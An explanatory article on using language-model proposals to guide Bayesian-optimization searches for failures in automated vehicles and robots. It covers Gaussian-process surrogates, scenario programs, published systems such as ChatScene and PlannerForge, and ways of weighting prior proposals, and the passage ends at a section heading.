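# Using language-model proposals to guide surrogate-based search for robot failures

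## Searching for robot failures with few tests

Surrogate-based failure search is used to test robots and automated vehicles when each test is slow or expensive. Engineers run a few tests, fit a fast statistical model (the surrogate) to the results, and use its predictions to pick the next test. They hope to find a failure, such as a collision or a missed grasp, after tens of tests instead of thousands. The underlying technique, Bayesian optimization, looks for the lowest or highest value of a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate, and has roots in the 1960s. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use of Bayesian optimization on robot hardware to 2007, when researchers used it to tune a robot's gait. In recent systems, a language model suggests where failures might be, and the search starts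 from those suggestions or takes them into account as it runs.

Testing robots is slow. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three table-top tasks, varying only object position, table height and camera viewpoint. Each trial took about a minute, including the operator's time to set up the next scene. Covering every valid combination took 2,331 trials, or close to 39 hours, and all of them would have to be repeated if the robot were retrained.

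### Scenarios, rollouts and safety scores

Suppose another car cuts in ahead of an automated car on a motorway. The *system under test* is the robot policy, vehicle controller or perception module whose failures the engineers are looking for, in this case the automated car's controller. A *scenario* is one fully specified test, consisting of the scene, the other actors, their behaviour and all numerical settings. Here the settings are the gap at which the other car enters the lane, its speed, and the moment it starts to move across. Changing the gap from 20 m to 21 m gives a different scenario. A *rollout* is one execution of a scenario, in simulation or on hardware.

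Each rollout yields a *safety score*, a number that falls as the system comes closer to failing. For collisions, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) names the miss distance, the smallest distance between the two vehicles, as a common choice. Another is the time to collision, the seconds left before impact if both cars held their course and speed. The choice matters because a measure can miss some crashes. In the cut-in simulations in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), some of the cars cutting in hit the tested car from the side. The time-to-collision measure missed these crashes because it applied only to a vehicle in front.

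Write x for the list of settings and f(x) for the safety score of the resulting rollout. Failure search means finding scenarios with

f(x) < ε

where ε is a threshold that engineers fix beforehand, say 1 m of clearance. Corso and colleagues call this falsification. It is hard because every value of f(x) costs a rollout, and because the system is a black box: its inner workings are unknown, or too complex to reason about, so nobody can solve for x on paper. The naive method is to draw scenarios at random until one fails. If one scenario in a thousand fails, that takes a thousand rollouts on average, and mature systems can fail far more rarely.

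### The surrogate and the rule for choosing

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every scenario, tried or untried, it gives a predicted score μ(x) (the mean) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is; the square of σ(x) is the variance. Both rest on a kernel, a formula for how similar two scenarios are. A common one, written here for a single setting, is

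k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Two identical scenarios get the full value s². The value shrinks towards zero as the settings move apart, and the length scale ℓ governs how fast. With several settings, each can have its own length scale, so that a metre of gap need not count the same as a metre per second of speed. After some tests with scores y, the prediction for an untried scenario is

μ(x) = m + kₓᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

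σ²(x) = s² − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ

Here m is the score engineers assume before any test, kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each past test, and K holds the kernel values among the past tests. If repeated runs of one scenario give different scores, engineers add a noise term to the diagonal of K. The prediction is close to a past test's result when x is near that test, and the uncertainty there is small. As x moves away from all past tests, the prediction approaches m and the uncertainty approaches s.

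An *acquisition function* turns these two numbers into a choice of the next test. One of the simplest is the lower confidence bound, which picks the scenario with the smallest value of

μ(x) − βσ(x)

A scenario can rank first because its predicted score is low or because that prediction is very uncertain, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Stenger and colleagues prefer other rules in practice because results depend heavily on β, but this rule is the easiest to follow by hand.

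In this example with invented numbers, the speed and timing of the cut-in stay fixed and only the gap varies, from 5 m to 50 m in steps of 5 m. The score is the closest distance between the cars in metres, and anything below 1 m counts as a failure. The settings are m = 8, s = 4, ℓ = 10 and β = 2. Two opening tests, at gaps of 20 m and 40 m, give scores of 7 and 9. The table shows the surrogate's predictions after these tests at some of the untried gaps (the bounds come from unrounded values).

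| Gap | Round 1: μ | σ | μ − 2σ | Round 2: μ | σ | μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7.6 | 3.8 | **0.1** | 2.0 (tested) | – | – |
| 10 m | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | **0.4** |
| 30 m | 8.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 50 m | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

In round 1 the predictions barely differ, so the rule picks the gap with the most uncertainty, which is 5 m, the farthest from any past test. That rollout ends with 2 m between the cars, which is close but not a failure. The refitted surrogate then predicts a low score at the neighbouring gap of 10 m, with fairly low uncertainty, and the rule picks 10 m because of the low prediction. This rollout, the fourth test, ends in a failure, with 0.4 m between the cars. The imaginary controller brakes at full force for a car 5 m ahead but too gently for one 10 m ahead, so the smallest gap is not the most dangerous, though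 a person might have guessed it was.

### The loop on a real motion planner

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on their own motion planner, which steers a simulated car behind another vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. They maximised a criticality score instead of minimising a safety score as described above, which is the same search with the sign reversed. They varied the speed of the car, the speed of the vehicle ahead, and the initial distance between them. To know the right answer in advance, they first simulated a full grid of 1,331 scenarios, with eleven values for each of the three settings. In 56 of them the car left the road, and in 52 the planner could find no solution from the outset.

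They then started afresh with 15 seed scenarios spread evenly over the ranges, fitted a Gaussian process, and let an acquisition function choose further scenarios until the search had found both kinds of failure or used 150 rollouts. They compared two acquisition functions, with ten runs for each version. Thompson sampling draws one random function that fits the surrogate and tests the scenario where that function is worst. Probability of improvement greedily tests the scenario most likely to give a worse result than any so far. When the surrogate was trained on the car's sideways displacement, Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure, but probability of improvement missed one kind in five of ten runs because, after the first failure, its tests stayed close to it.

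The median number of rollouts before the first failure of each kind was below 100, which the paper compares with the 1,331 rollouts in the full grid. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, because finding one failure doesn't require running the full grid. Since 108 of the 1,331 scenarios fail, random draws from the grid would find a failure about every 12 tests, and one of each kind after about 36 tests on average. The study has no random-search baseline, and a median reported only as below 100 doesn't show whether the surrogate did better than chance.

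The same doubt applies to the larger experiment, which added the car's lateral starting position, the wind and the road friction. Its grid had 19,800 scenarios, more than a third of which failed. One run of the loop needed 472 rollouts to find a scenario that the planner could not solve, although about one in 27 scenarios in the grid is unsolvable for the planner. The loop found these scenarios much sooner when it alternated between two scores, sideways displacement and solver status.

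*Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test. It uses ProSim, a traffic simulator that accepts prompts for the drivers it simulates. Each prompt was a goal position on the road rather than a sentence, and Bayesian optimization chose the goals. With 75 rollouts each, the goals chosen using the surrogate led to a collision 16% of the time when the other car started in front, 35% when it started front right and 21% when it started behind. Well-spread random goals led to collisions 0%, 12% and 3% of the time. A surrogate can therefore clearly beat random selection with the same number of rollouts. But the search varies only goal positions, which Mondelli and colleagues point out cannot express a drunk, distracted or panicking driver.

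### Why the start is weak

Neither study gave its search any information about where to begin, which is normal practice. Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with about d + 4 random or evenly spread tests for d settings. The surrogate's length scales must then be estimated from those few scores, and the estimates can be poor. Away from the tests, the surrogate predicts m, which is nearly always uninformative. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three reported an m other than zero or a constant. Liao and colleagues spent 30 of their 100 trials on random configurations before using the surrogate to choose any. They aimed to map the robot's performance everywhere, not to find failures. Their surrogate typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials, but they still call random testing a strong baseline.

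Each added setting multiplies the number of scenarios. With eleven values per setting, three settings give 1,331 scenarios and six give 1.77 million. The grid of 19,800 was possible only because it was much coarser. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for a standard Gaussian-process search with a confidence-bound rule at roughly ten settings. According to *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), the surrogate often marks several directions in a large space as "equally promising", and the search can get stuck in one neighbourhood.

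Before the search can start, someone has to choose the settings it can vary. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, describes a cut-in with a short list of settings, including the initial speeds of the two cars and the sideways speed of the one cutting in. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that the regulation selects these "without further explanation". They took 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways and simulated each at ten different following distances, using both the recorded movement and a version rebuilt from a few settings. The choice of settings significantly changed which simulations failed.

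The regulation's version, for example, keeps the forward speed of the cutting-in car constant. A controller that fails only when that car brakes after cutting in would pass every test this description can produce, so no surrogate could reveal the failure, however many rollouts it had. Martin and colleagues face the same limit in their audit of a system that detects aircraft. An expert fixed five categories, such as cloud cover and season, with 1,440 combinations, and they leave removing the need for that expert to future work.

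Engineers use language models to fill this gap. A *proposal* is a scenario, range or region that a language model suggests as likely to cause a failure. It can replace the blind opening tests or narrow the ranges. A model that writes a scenario program, which is code that defines a family of scenarios, can also add a setting nobody had listed, such as braking after the cut-in.

### Two senses of "prior", and two questions

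Researchers often call such a proposal a prior. Strictly, a prior is a probability weight over scenarios, assigned before testing. Ramezani and colleagues use the word this way. In their method, an engineer states where failures are likely, for instance at the extremes of the permitted inputs, and the acquisition function favours those places. They found this most useful when only a few simulations could be run. The word is also used loosely for any proposal that shapes where the search begins. For example, if a language model writes five scenes and the engineers run those first instead of five random ones, the search gets a *warm start*. This involves no probabilities, and the surrogate treats the five results like any others.

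The value of language-model proposals depends partly on whether they lead to failures in fewer tests than a search started without them or random sampling. A full grid is too weak a baseline, since almost any method needs fewer tests than a full grid. Their value also depends on whether they lead to more than *described failures*, which are those already covered by human-written hazard descriptions, categories or crash reports. Language models learn from such text, so a model may readily suggest a sudden cut-in at close range but never suggest the 10 m gap at which a particular controller brakes too gently.

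## What the language model writes and how it becomes a runnable test

To simulate "a car cuts in at close range and brakes", a simulator needs a map, a position and speed for every vehicle, and rules for how each one moves. Software has to supply whatever the language model leaves out. The model's output format determines how much the software must add and which settings an optimizer can vary afterwards. From most to least constrained, a model may pick keywords from fixed lists, fill numbers into a fixed grammar, write ranges for named parameters, or write a whole scenario program.

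### Keywords and numbers

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, turn US crash reports into driving tests mainly through keywords. (A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small formal language for one kind of task.) GPT-4o mini reads a crash's written summary and sketch, along with the relevant traffic rules, then fills in a form with four parts: the environment, the road network, the vehicles, and the rules that a driver broke. The weather is described by one of eight words, such as "rainy" or "notmentioned". Each vehicle is a car or a truck, with a behaviour such as "turn left" and a position relative to something else in the scene.

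In one of their cases, a driver reportedly fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into an oncoming car. The keywords can record a straight two-lane road, daylight, clouds and two cars heading towards each other, but not the angle or speed of the drift, which could determine whether a controller has time to swerve. The prompt lets the model invent a keyword when none fits, but a new keyword is useful only if later software can turn it into a movement. Keywords let engineers check every answer against a list and count the combinations (Martin and colleagues counted 1,440).

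The model can specify somewhat more when it writes numbers in a fixed grammar. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing motion planners. A user might ask for a Munich intersection with light traffic and a turning truck. The model converts this request into a record with five fields: location, road types, traffic density, the number of vehicles of each type, and duration. Ordinary software then downloads the street map, and the traffic simulator SUMO moves the vehicles.

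Because the model never writes a coordinate or a path, it cannot put a car inside a building or make it jump sideways. This record also cannot make the truck cut the corner, because SUMO's driving rules decide how it turns. Other systems use different numbers. For robot arms, a model may choose points on an object, and an optimizer then deforms the object at those points.

### Ranges and scenario programs

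A language model can give a test parameter a single number, which produces one test, or a range from which a later search picks values. In *LeGEND* (2024), one language model rewrites an accident report as an ordered list of starting positions and interactions. A second model converts the list into a logical scenario, a formal description with open parameters, and a conventional search then looks for dangerous values. The search can change the numbers but cannot add a vehicle or reorder the events.

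To change those as well, the model has to write a program. The most common language for this is Scenic, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues designed for testing systems that rely on machine learning (*Scenic*, 2020). A Scenic program looks like Python and describes a distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the vehicles and people in them. It can also impose constraints, some of which must always hold.

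Here is an invented program for the cut-in, in simplified Scenic-like notation:

```
weather   = 'ClearNoon'          # fixed
EGO_SPEED = 25                   # fixed (m/s)

CUT_IN_GAP  = Range(5, 50)       # OPEN: the optimizer searches this (m)
OTHER_SPEED = Range(15, 22)      # OPEN: the optimizer searches this (m/s)
BRAKE       = Range(0, 1)        # OPEN: the optimizer searches this

behavior CutInThenBrake:
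    drive at OTHER_SPEED until distance to ego < CUT_IN_GAP
    change to the left lane
    brake with strength BRAKE

ego   = Car in left lane, driving at EGO_SPEED
other = Car in right lane, 60 m ahead of ego,
        with behavior CutInThenBrake
require ego can see other
```

The "ego" is the tested car. The optimizer's list of settings, x, has three entries, one for each line marked OPEN. If the controller fails at a gap of 10 m, the search can find that failure even though that value is not in the language model's output. Setting BRAKE to 0 gives the cut-in of UN Regulation 157, and higher values add the braking that the regulation's cut-in lacks.

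The search will never test rain, a second car, a cut-in from the other side or a gap of 60 m, however long it runs. If the model had written Range(2, 6) for the gap, the search could not have found the failure at 10 m either. The plan also cannot change during a rollout. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scripted methods keep a scenario's definition fixed while it runs. The other car can react to the ego only in ways already written into the program.

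Some attributes of the scene, such as the colour of the other car, are neither fixed by the program nor searched. Scenic draws these missing attributes at random, according to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write Scenic code. If the tested system uses a camera, the colour may affect the result, and two rollouts with the same x can then give different safety scores, which adds noise to the surrogate's data.

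A model can also write a probability distribution instead of a range. *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language* (Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) uses distributions for details that a police report omits. The system, now usually called ScenicNL, prompts a model to play three crash reconstruction experts who debate what is missing and how uncertain it is. For a collision with a cyclist, the model gave the bicycle's speed a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.

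Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so this cyclist rides at about 36 km/h. An ordinary cycling speed of 18 km/h is five standard deviations below the mean, and random sampling would produce a speed that low about once in 3.5 million draws. In practice, the distribution removes most everyday cycling from the test, even though it looks like a careful statement of uncertainty.

### ChatScene step by step

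Fewer than 30 Scenic programs were publicly available when Elmaaroufi and colleagues wrote their paper, so language models had seen very little of the language. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) found that models asked for Scenic code often wrote programs that didn't compile or that called nonexistent functions. ChatScene, an early system of this kind, avoids the problem by having the model write only English and taking the code from a database.

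The process starts with a request for a dangerous situation on, say, a straight road. The model writes that the car in front brakes suddenly as the ego vehicle approaches. It then splits this description into the other car's behaviour, the shape of the road, and the starting positions.

A separate text-matching model converts each part into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The database holds short pieces of Scenic code, each with an English description, and returns the piece whose description has the closest vector. Zhang and colleagues took the first pieces from Scenic's published examples, used GPT-4 to write more, and corrected those by hand. ChatScene completes the program by joining the three retrieved pieces to a standard opening that sets the map and the car model.

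In the braking example, three numbers stay open: the other car's speed (0 to 10), the distance at which it brakes (0 to 20), and how hard it brakes (0 to 1). ChatScene draws values from these ranges and runs them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. After every ten runs it takes the values that led to collisions, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and narrows each range to

[μ − σ, μ + σ]

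This is much cruder than the Gaussian process described earlier, because it assumes that the dangerous values form a single cluster. Suppose three early collisions happen at speeds of 1, 8 and 9 m/s. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the new range is 2.4 to 9.6 m/s. The next runs exclude the speed of the slow collision, 1 m/s, but still cover the middle speeds, where no collision has occurred.

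For each description and route, ChatScene runs 50 simulations and keeps the two collisions with the worst overall driving score. Zhang and colleagues made this selection with a stand-in driver trained by reinforcement learning, then tested the selected scenes on three such drivers. Averaged over eight types of traffic situation, 83% of the scenes ended in a collision, against 68% for the best of four methods without a language model. The gap was large for an obstacle on a straight road (89% against 51%) but small for an unprotected left turn (75% against 70%). Retraining the stand-in driver on ChatScene's scenes lowered its collision rate on unseen routes from 56% to 4%, while the best alternative lowered it to 14%.

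These rates don't measure how quickly ChatScene finds failures. It ran 50 simulations for each combination of five descriptions and ten routes, or 2,500 per traffic situation, to select 100 scenes. Nearly all of the selected scenes had already made the stand-in driver crash. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the written descriptions from that of narrowing the ranges. A competing method that started from one fixed description and tuned its numbers in the same way might have come closer to ChatScene's results.

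### Code that fails, and code that runs but is wrong

Later systems went back to having the model write the code, but gave it more help. ScenicNL passes each part of a program to the Scenic compiler and, if that part fails to compile, returns the error message to the model for another attempt. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the resulting programs had correct syntax, compared with 26% for the best simple prompting method and 1% for a bare request. They used models from the GPT-3.5 generation.

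A program with correct syntax can still be wrong, because compiling doesn't check types or whether the scene matches the report. Human experts rated the programs' accuracy at 4.1 out of 5, but only for the easiest reports, which had one other moving road user. Many of the harder reports needed roads that CARLA's maps lack. An overtaking manoeuvre failed because Scenic had no command for it and the model first had to break it down into lane changes and changes of speed.

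*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 123 descriptions from UN regulations, US crash data and a public driving benchmark. Its system has the model write a program piece by piece, starting with the road, and shows it the code so far before each new piece. None of Gemini 3 Flash's programs ran with a bare prompt, but 76% ran with syntax rules, worked examples, step-by-step instructions and retrieved code. The researchers also used the same language model to run ChatScene and NL2Scenic, the system from *David vs. Goliath* that writes a whole program at once. Human evaluators then checked the scenes that ran against their descriptions.

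| System | Programs that ran | Match with description | Match for moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 30% | 37% | 8% |
| NL2Scenic | 16% | 67% | 33% |

The last column matters most for finding failures because the movements of other road users usually create the danger. All three systems do worse there than on the scene as a whole. ChatScene scores 8% because, when a description goes beyond its database, it still returns the nearest piece of code, however poor the fit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatScene, which Zhang and colleagues built and hand-corrected for a narrower set of situations.

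A person can repair much of this. *ScenicRules* (2026) generates Scenic programs from collision reports with a simple prompt and a few examples, and the programs typically need only minor corrections by hand. Newer models also write better code than those in the table, so the share of programs that fail to run has probably fallen, but that alone would not make the moving objects match.

### What two 2026 systems check before a test runs

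Safa and colleagues do not have the language model write any Scenic code. Their work extends TARGET, an earlier system that turns traffic rules into driving tests. They say TARGET converts each rule into a structured description, then looks up concrete positions on a map. The result is one fixed test with nothing for an optimizer to vary, but they wanted many versions of each crash.

After filling in the keywords, the model gets a second prompt to check every field against the summary, sketch and traffic rules and correct whatever they don't support. A conventional program then standardises the words, supplies missing values and inserts everything into a prewritten template for one of four road layouts. Syntax errors are unlikely because people wrote the template. The template also replaces some fixed numbers with ranges, so a speed of 10 m/s becomes 8 to 12 m/s, and starting distances can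 vary from 15 to 20 m.

In 50 cases, the model's keywords matched a human-written answer 100% of the time for the environment and road network, and 97% to 98% of the time for the vehicles and broken rules. These figures show that the model reads crash reports well, but they don't measure what the keywords leave out, because the people writing the reference answers had to use the same format. For example, an answer can score 100% even if it omits the angle at which the sleeping driver drifted.

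Comparing the finished scenes with the original reports is more informative. Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 random versions of each scenario, and two assessors rated 20 representative samples. For the two best-scoring road layouts, more than 80% of ratings were a full match. For T-intersections, nearly 90% were a full or mostly full match. With only 20 samples, the assessors could easily have missed a rare combination of values that makes a scene depart from the reported crash.

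PlannerForge uses software to check that the record has the right fields, the scene loads, at least one other vehicle moves in it, and the planner can drive through it. Of 200 requests, 193 produced a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based system without a language model. PlannerForge's scenarios had 92% to 96% of the requested cities, road types and vehicles.

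Even so, a scenario that runs can be physically impossible. Gao and colleagues compared PlannerForge's tool for editing existing scenarios with From-Words-to-Collisions, an earlier system in which the language model writes new vehicle coordinates directly. All 200 scenarios edited by the earlier system ran, but only 31% were physically valid. PlannerForge sends most edits through SUMO, which calculates the movements, and at least 94% were physically valid. If a planner crashes into a car whose movement is physically impossible, engineers learn nothing about the planner. A search for low safety scores tends to favour such scenes, because a car that moves impossibly is hard to avoid.

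In PlannerForge, the other vehicles follow recorded paths and don't react to the ego vehicle, so they can drive into collisions that a human driver might brake to avoid.

### From a behaviour back to its causes

All these systems start from a description of a situation and then observe how the tested system behaves. *ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a behaviour, such as a car stopping abruptly, and uses a language model to propose what could have caused it.

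The model might suggest a pedestrian in the road, an ambulance coming from behind, or a fallen tree. A second query removes implausible causes, such as a pedestrian in another city. ReGen then looks for the necessary objects in a list of what the simulator contains. CARLA has an ambulance with a siren that can be on or off, so ReGen keeps that cause. It has no falling tree, so ReGen drops that one.

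For each remaining cause, the model writes a sequence of events, such as an ambulance approaching and coming close, the car braking and stopping, and the ambulance passing. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, then chooses positions and speeds that make this order possible. In one published example, the ambulance starts 25 m behind the car in the next lane. The simulation counts as valid only if the events finish as planned. This worked for 80% of driving scenarios, and most of the rest failed because their conditions were too strict to satisfy together. The rate for robot arms was 78%, and the simulator often could not represent the cause. For example, it does not model temperature, so a scenario in which a robot turns on a tap to thaw vegetables becomes a scene where the vegetables sit near the tap without thawing.

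This approach suits engineers who have seen a robot behave oddly and want to know where else it might happen. But in ReGen's driving scenes, the ego car follows a planned route under simple controllers, so its abrupt stop is scripted. To turn the scene into a test, engineers have to replace that car with the system under test. The solver also returns values that fit the described scene but need not be the most dangerous ones, so an optimizer would still be needed to search for those.

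Nguyen and colleagues converted some of ReGen's scenes to Scenic by hand and ran them on the benchmark that ChatScene used. For turning obstacles, ReGen's scenes led to collisions 83% of the time, compared with 70% for ChatScene. For obstacles on a straight road and for lane changes, the two were within a percentage point of each other. For passing another vehicle, ReGen reached 77%. Its results table lists ChatScene at 79% for that situation, but ChatScene reports 93% there and 79% for red-light running. On this evidence, reasoning backwards from a behaviour gives more varied causes but does not reliably give more collisions.

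### Changed values and merged descriptions

Invalid code produces an error message, but information lost from the crash report is harder to notice because the test still runs normally. If the report omits a vehicle's speed, the pipeline of Safa and colleagues sets it to 10 m/s, which the template widens to a range of 8 to 12 m/s (roughly 29 to 43 km/h). If the original crash happened at motorway speed, the search never tests speeds close to it. When the report doesn't give the other car's direction, the software treats it as oncoming because that is the most dangerous case, so a rear-end crash could become a head-on one.

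PlannerForge likewise replaces missing or invalid fields with standard values. Its planner can only drive a car, but 42 of the 200 test requests asked for a motorcycle, bicycle or scooter as the ego vehicle. For these requests, the system puts the requested vehicle into the surrounding traffic and tests a car instead. The scenario can pass every check even though the user asked for something else.

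Software can also clip an out-of-range number, moving it to the nearest permitted value. If a model proposes a speed of 60 m/s and the limit is 40 m/s, the test runs at 40 m/s. Engineers need to record 40 m/s as the tested value, or the surrogate will be trained to associate the result with 60 m/s, a speed that was never tested.

Different sentences may also produce the same test. This is partly intentional in ChatScene, whose database stores several phrasings for each piece of code so that "brakes suddenly" and "slams on the brakes" retrieve the same behaviour. But "brakes, releases, then brakes again" may also retrieve that behaviour if the database has nothing closer. PlannerForge offers six driving styles when it edits a vehicle's behaviour, so an impatient driver and an angry one may both become "Aggressive".

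The variety of a model's descriptions is a poor guide to the variety of the tests. If two descriptions retrieve the same three pieces of code, they give the optimizer the same ranges to search, and an optimizer that searches both uses its rollouts on the same space twice. Nguyen and colleagues measured the diversity of ReGen's driving scenarios by comparing their texts, and found them more varied than ChatScene's. Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart the other road users were in different simulations, which is closer to what the tested system encounters.

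## How proposals enter the surrogate, and what wrong ones cost

Suppose a language model suggests that the automated car fails when another car cuts in at a gap of 45 m or more. This is wrong in the invented cut-in example, where the controller fails at 10 m. How much the mistake harms the search depends on how engineers use the suggestion. They can run it as an initial test, build it into the scores that the surrogate assumes before testing, use it to weight the acquisition function, or limit the search to the suggested gaps.

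| Route | What the proposal changes | Can later tests overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| First test points | The surrogate's opening data | Yes |
| Mean function | The score assumed before any test | Yes, but only near tested scenarios |
| Weight on the acquisition function | The ranking of untested scenarios | Yes, if no scenario's weight is zero |
| Limits on the search space | Which scenarios the search can test | No |

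### First tests and the mean function

In a warm start, the surrogate's first data are the results of the k scenarios that the model proposed:

D₀ = {(x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₖ, f(xₖ))}

A bad proposal uses one rollout, and even a safe result gives the surrogate information about that part of the space. If all k scenarios are alike, they can also hurt the search indirectly, because they provide little information about the rest of the space and poor data for estimating the surrogate's length scales.

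A proposal lasts longer as a mean function. Engineers replace the constant m with a function m(x), which can assume low scores where the language model expects trouble:

μ(x) = m(x) + kₓᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

Here m(X) lists the assumed scores at the scenarios already tested. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) uses this approach. It subtracts a language model's predictions from the measured results, fits a Gaussian process to the differences, and adds the predictions back. The formula for σ(x) doesn't change, so the proposal shifts the surrogate's predictions without reducing their uncertainty.

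In the cut-in example, the engineers assumed a score of 8 m everywhere. Suppose they now assume 2 m at gaps of 45 m and 50 m, as the language model suggests, and keep 8 m elsewhere. After the same two opening tests, the lower confidence bound is smallest at 50 m, so the search goes there instead of to 5 m. Suppose that test ends with 9 m between the cars. The prediction at 45 m then rises from 3.0 m to 6.4 m, although nobody has tested that gap. The search moves on to 5 m and 10 m and finds the failure on the fifth test instead of the fourth.

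One test was enough to correct the mean here because there was only one setting to search. A test corrects the mean only within about one length scale of the tested point, so with six settings, the mean can be wrong over a region that takes many tests to correct.

### Weights that fade

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, leave the surrogate alone and change the choice of the next test. A user supplies a weight π(x) for every x, which is the probability that x is where the function reaches its minimum. The simplest way to use it is to pick the scenario with the largest value of

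a(x) · π(x)

where a(x) is the acquisition value. This value has to be non-negative, with higher meaning better, so the lower confidence bound doesn't fit as it stands. Expected improvement does. It is the average amount by which a scenario would beat the lowest score so far, counting zero whenever it would not:

a(x) = E[max(f_best − f(x), 0)]

The trouble with this product is that the surrogate improves with every test while π(x) stays the same, so a badly placed prior would slow the search for good. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore raise the weight to a power that shrinks towards zero. They chose β/n, where n is the number of the test and β expresses the user's confidence (it is unrelated to the β in the lower confidence bound). The search then picks the largest value of

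a(x) · π(x)^(β/n)

As n grows, the exponent approaches zero, so every positive weight approaches 1 and the ranking returns to that of a(x) alone.

Take β = 10 and two scenarios. Scenario A has an acquisition value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9, because the language model expects a failure there. Scenario B has 0.5 and 0.1: the surrogate rates it 2.5 times higher, but the language model doubts it. A ranks first as long as

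0.2 × 0.9^(10/n) > 0.5 × 0.1^(10/n)

Dividing both sides by 0.2 × 0.1^(10/n) gives 9^(10/n) > 2.5, and taking logarithms gives

n < 10 × ln 9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 23.98

So A ranks first through test 23, and B from test 24.

| Test n | Exponent 10/n | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | **0.070** | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 1 | **0.180** | 0.050 |
| 23 | 0.435 | **0.1910** | 0.1837 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.1914 | **0.1916** |
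| 100 | 0.1 | 0.198 | **0.397** |

The calculation holds the acquisition values fixed, but in a real search they change after every test. If A were tested first and turned out safe, its acquisition value would drop sharply and the search would move to another scenario, probably one with a high weight. Test 24 is therefore a rough guide to how long the weights can delay testing in a region that scores much higher under the surrogate.

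The delay before the switch to B is proportional to β. In their experiments, Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of tests, which gives β = 10 for a budget of 100. With a budget of 50, β is 5 and the switch comes at test 12. In both cases, the language model's proposal delays the switch until nearly a quarter of the budget has been used.

They also proved a limit on the damage. With expected improvement, the worst-case gap between the best score found and the true minimum is at most

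(max π / min π)^(β/n)

times the corresponding gap without weights. How much this promises depends on the prior. For one set of tasks they used normal distributions with a standard deviation of 25% of each setting's range. If such a prior sits in the middle of six ranges, its peak is about 163,000 times as high as its corners, and with β = 5 the factor at test 50 is 3.3. They also tried a much narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 1%. Placed at one end of a single range, with β = 10, it gives a factor of about 10²¹⁷ at test 100, which is no guarantee at all.

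### Weights with a floor

A zero weight stays zero whatever the exponent, which is why Hvarfner and colleagues require every weight to be positive. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, build on an earlier method that avoids the problem with a floor. They multiply the acquisition value by

M(x) = (1 − α) + α π(x)

where π(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9. Even a scenario with π(x) = 0 keeps at least a tenth of its acquisition value. This multiplier does not fade, so the search leaves a bad region only when test results have lowered the acquisition values there far enough. With the numbers above, B ranks first from the very first test if α is below about 0.70. If α is higher, A stays ahead until the acquisition values change.

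Guiding the search also requires turning the language model's sentences into numbers. In HapBO, the model writes in a fixed vocabulary that can describe a peak along one setting, a promising combination of two settings, or a region to avoid. For one tuning task, it proposed a learning rate near 0.021 together with a tree depth of 8. Ordinary software then adds up the peaks and promising combinations, subtracts the regions to avoid, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. This happens once, before the search, which needs no further calls to the model.

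The software also sets the trust level, α, by multiplying the model's confidence rating by a factor that depends on the belief's source. The factor is 1 for a belief stated by a human expert and 0.65 for one from the model's own knowledge of the field. A belief of the second kind with medium confidence (0.5) therefore gets α = 0.325, the value used in most of the experiments.

### Limits that no test can overrule

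A hard limit replaces the full space with a smaller set S and picks the best scenario inside it:

next test = the x in S with the largest a(x)

If engineers follow the wrong suggestion and search only gaps from 45 m to 50 m, they can never find the failure at 10 m. Hvarfner and colleagues prefer weights partly because narrowing the search space can miss important regions.

The ranges in a scenario program are limits of this kind, so a guess that a language model writes there is in the one place where data cannot correct it, even if nobody meant the guess to be final. Engineers can avoid this by setting wide ranges themselves and using the model's narrower guess as a weight. In HapBO, engineers likewise define the permitted ranges separately, and no belief, not even one about a region to avoid, can remove a scenario from them.

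### How much good proposals help

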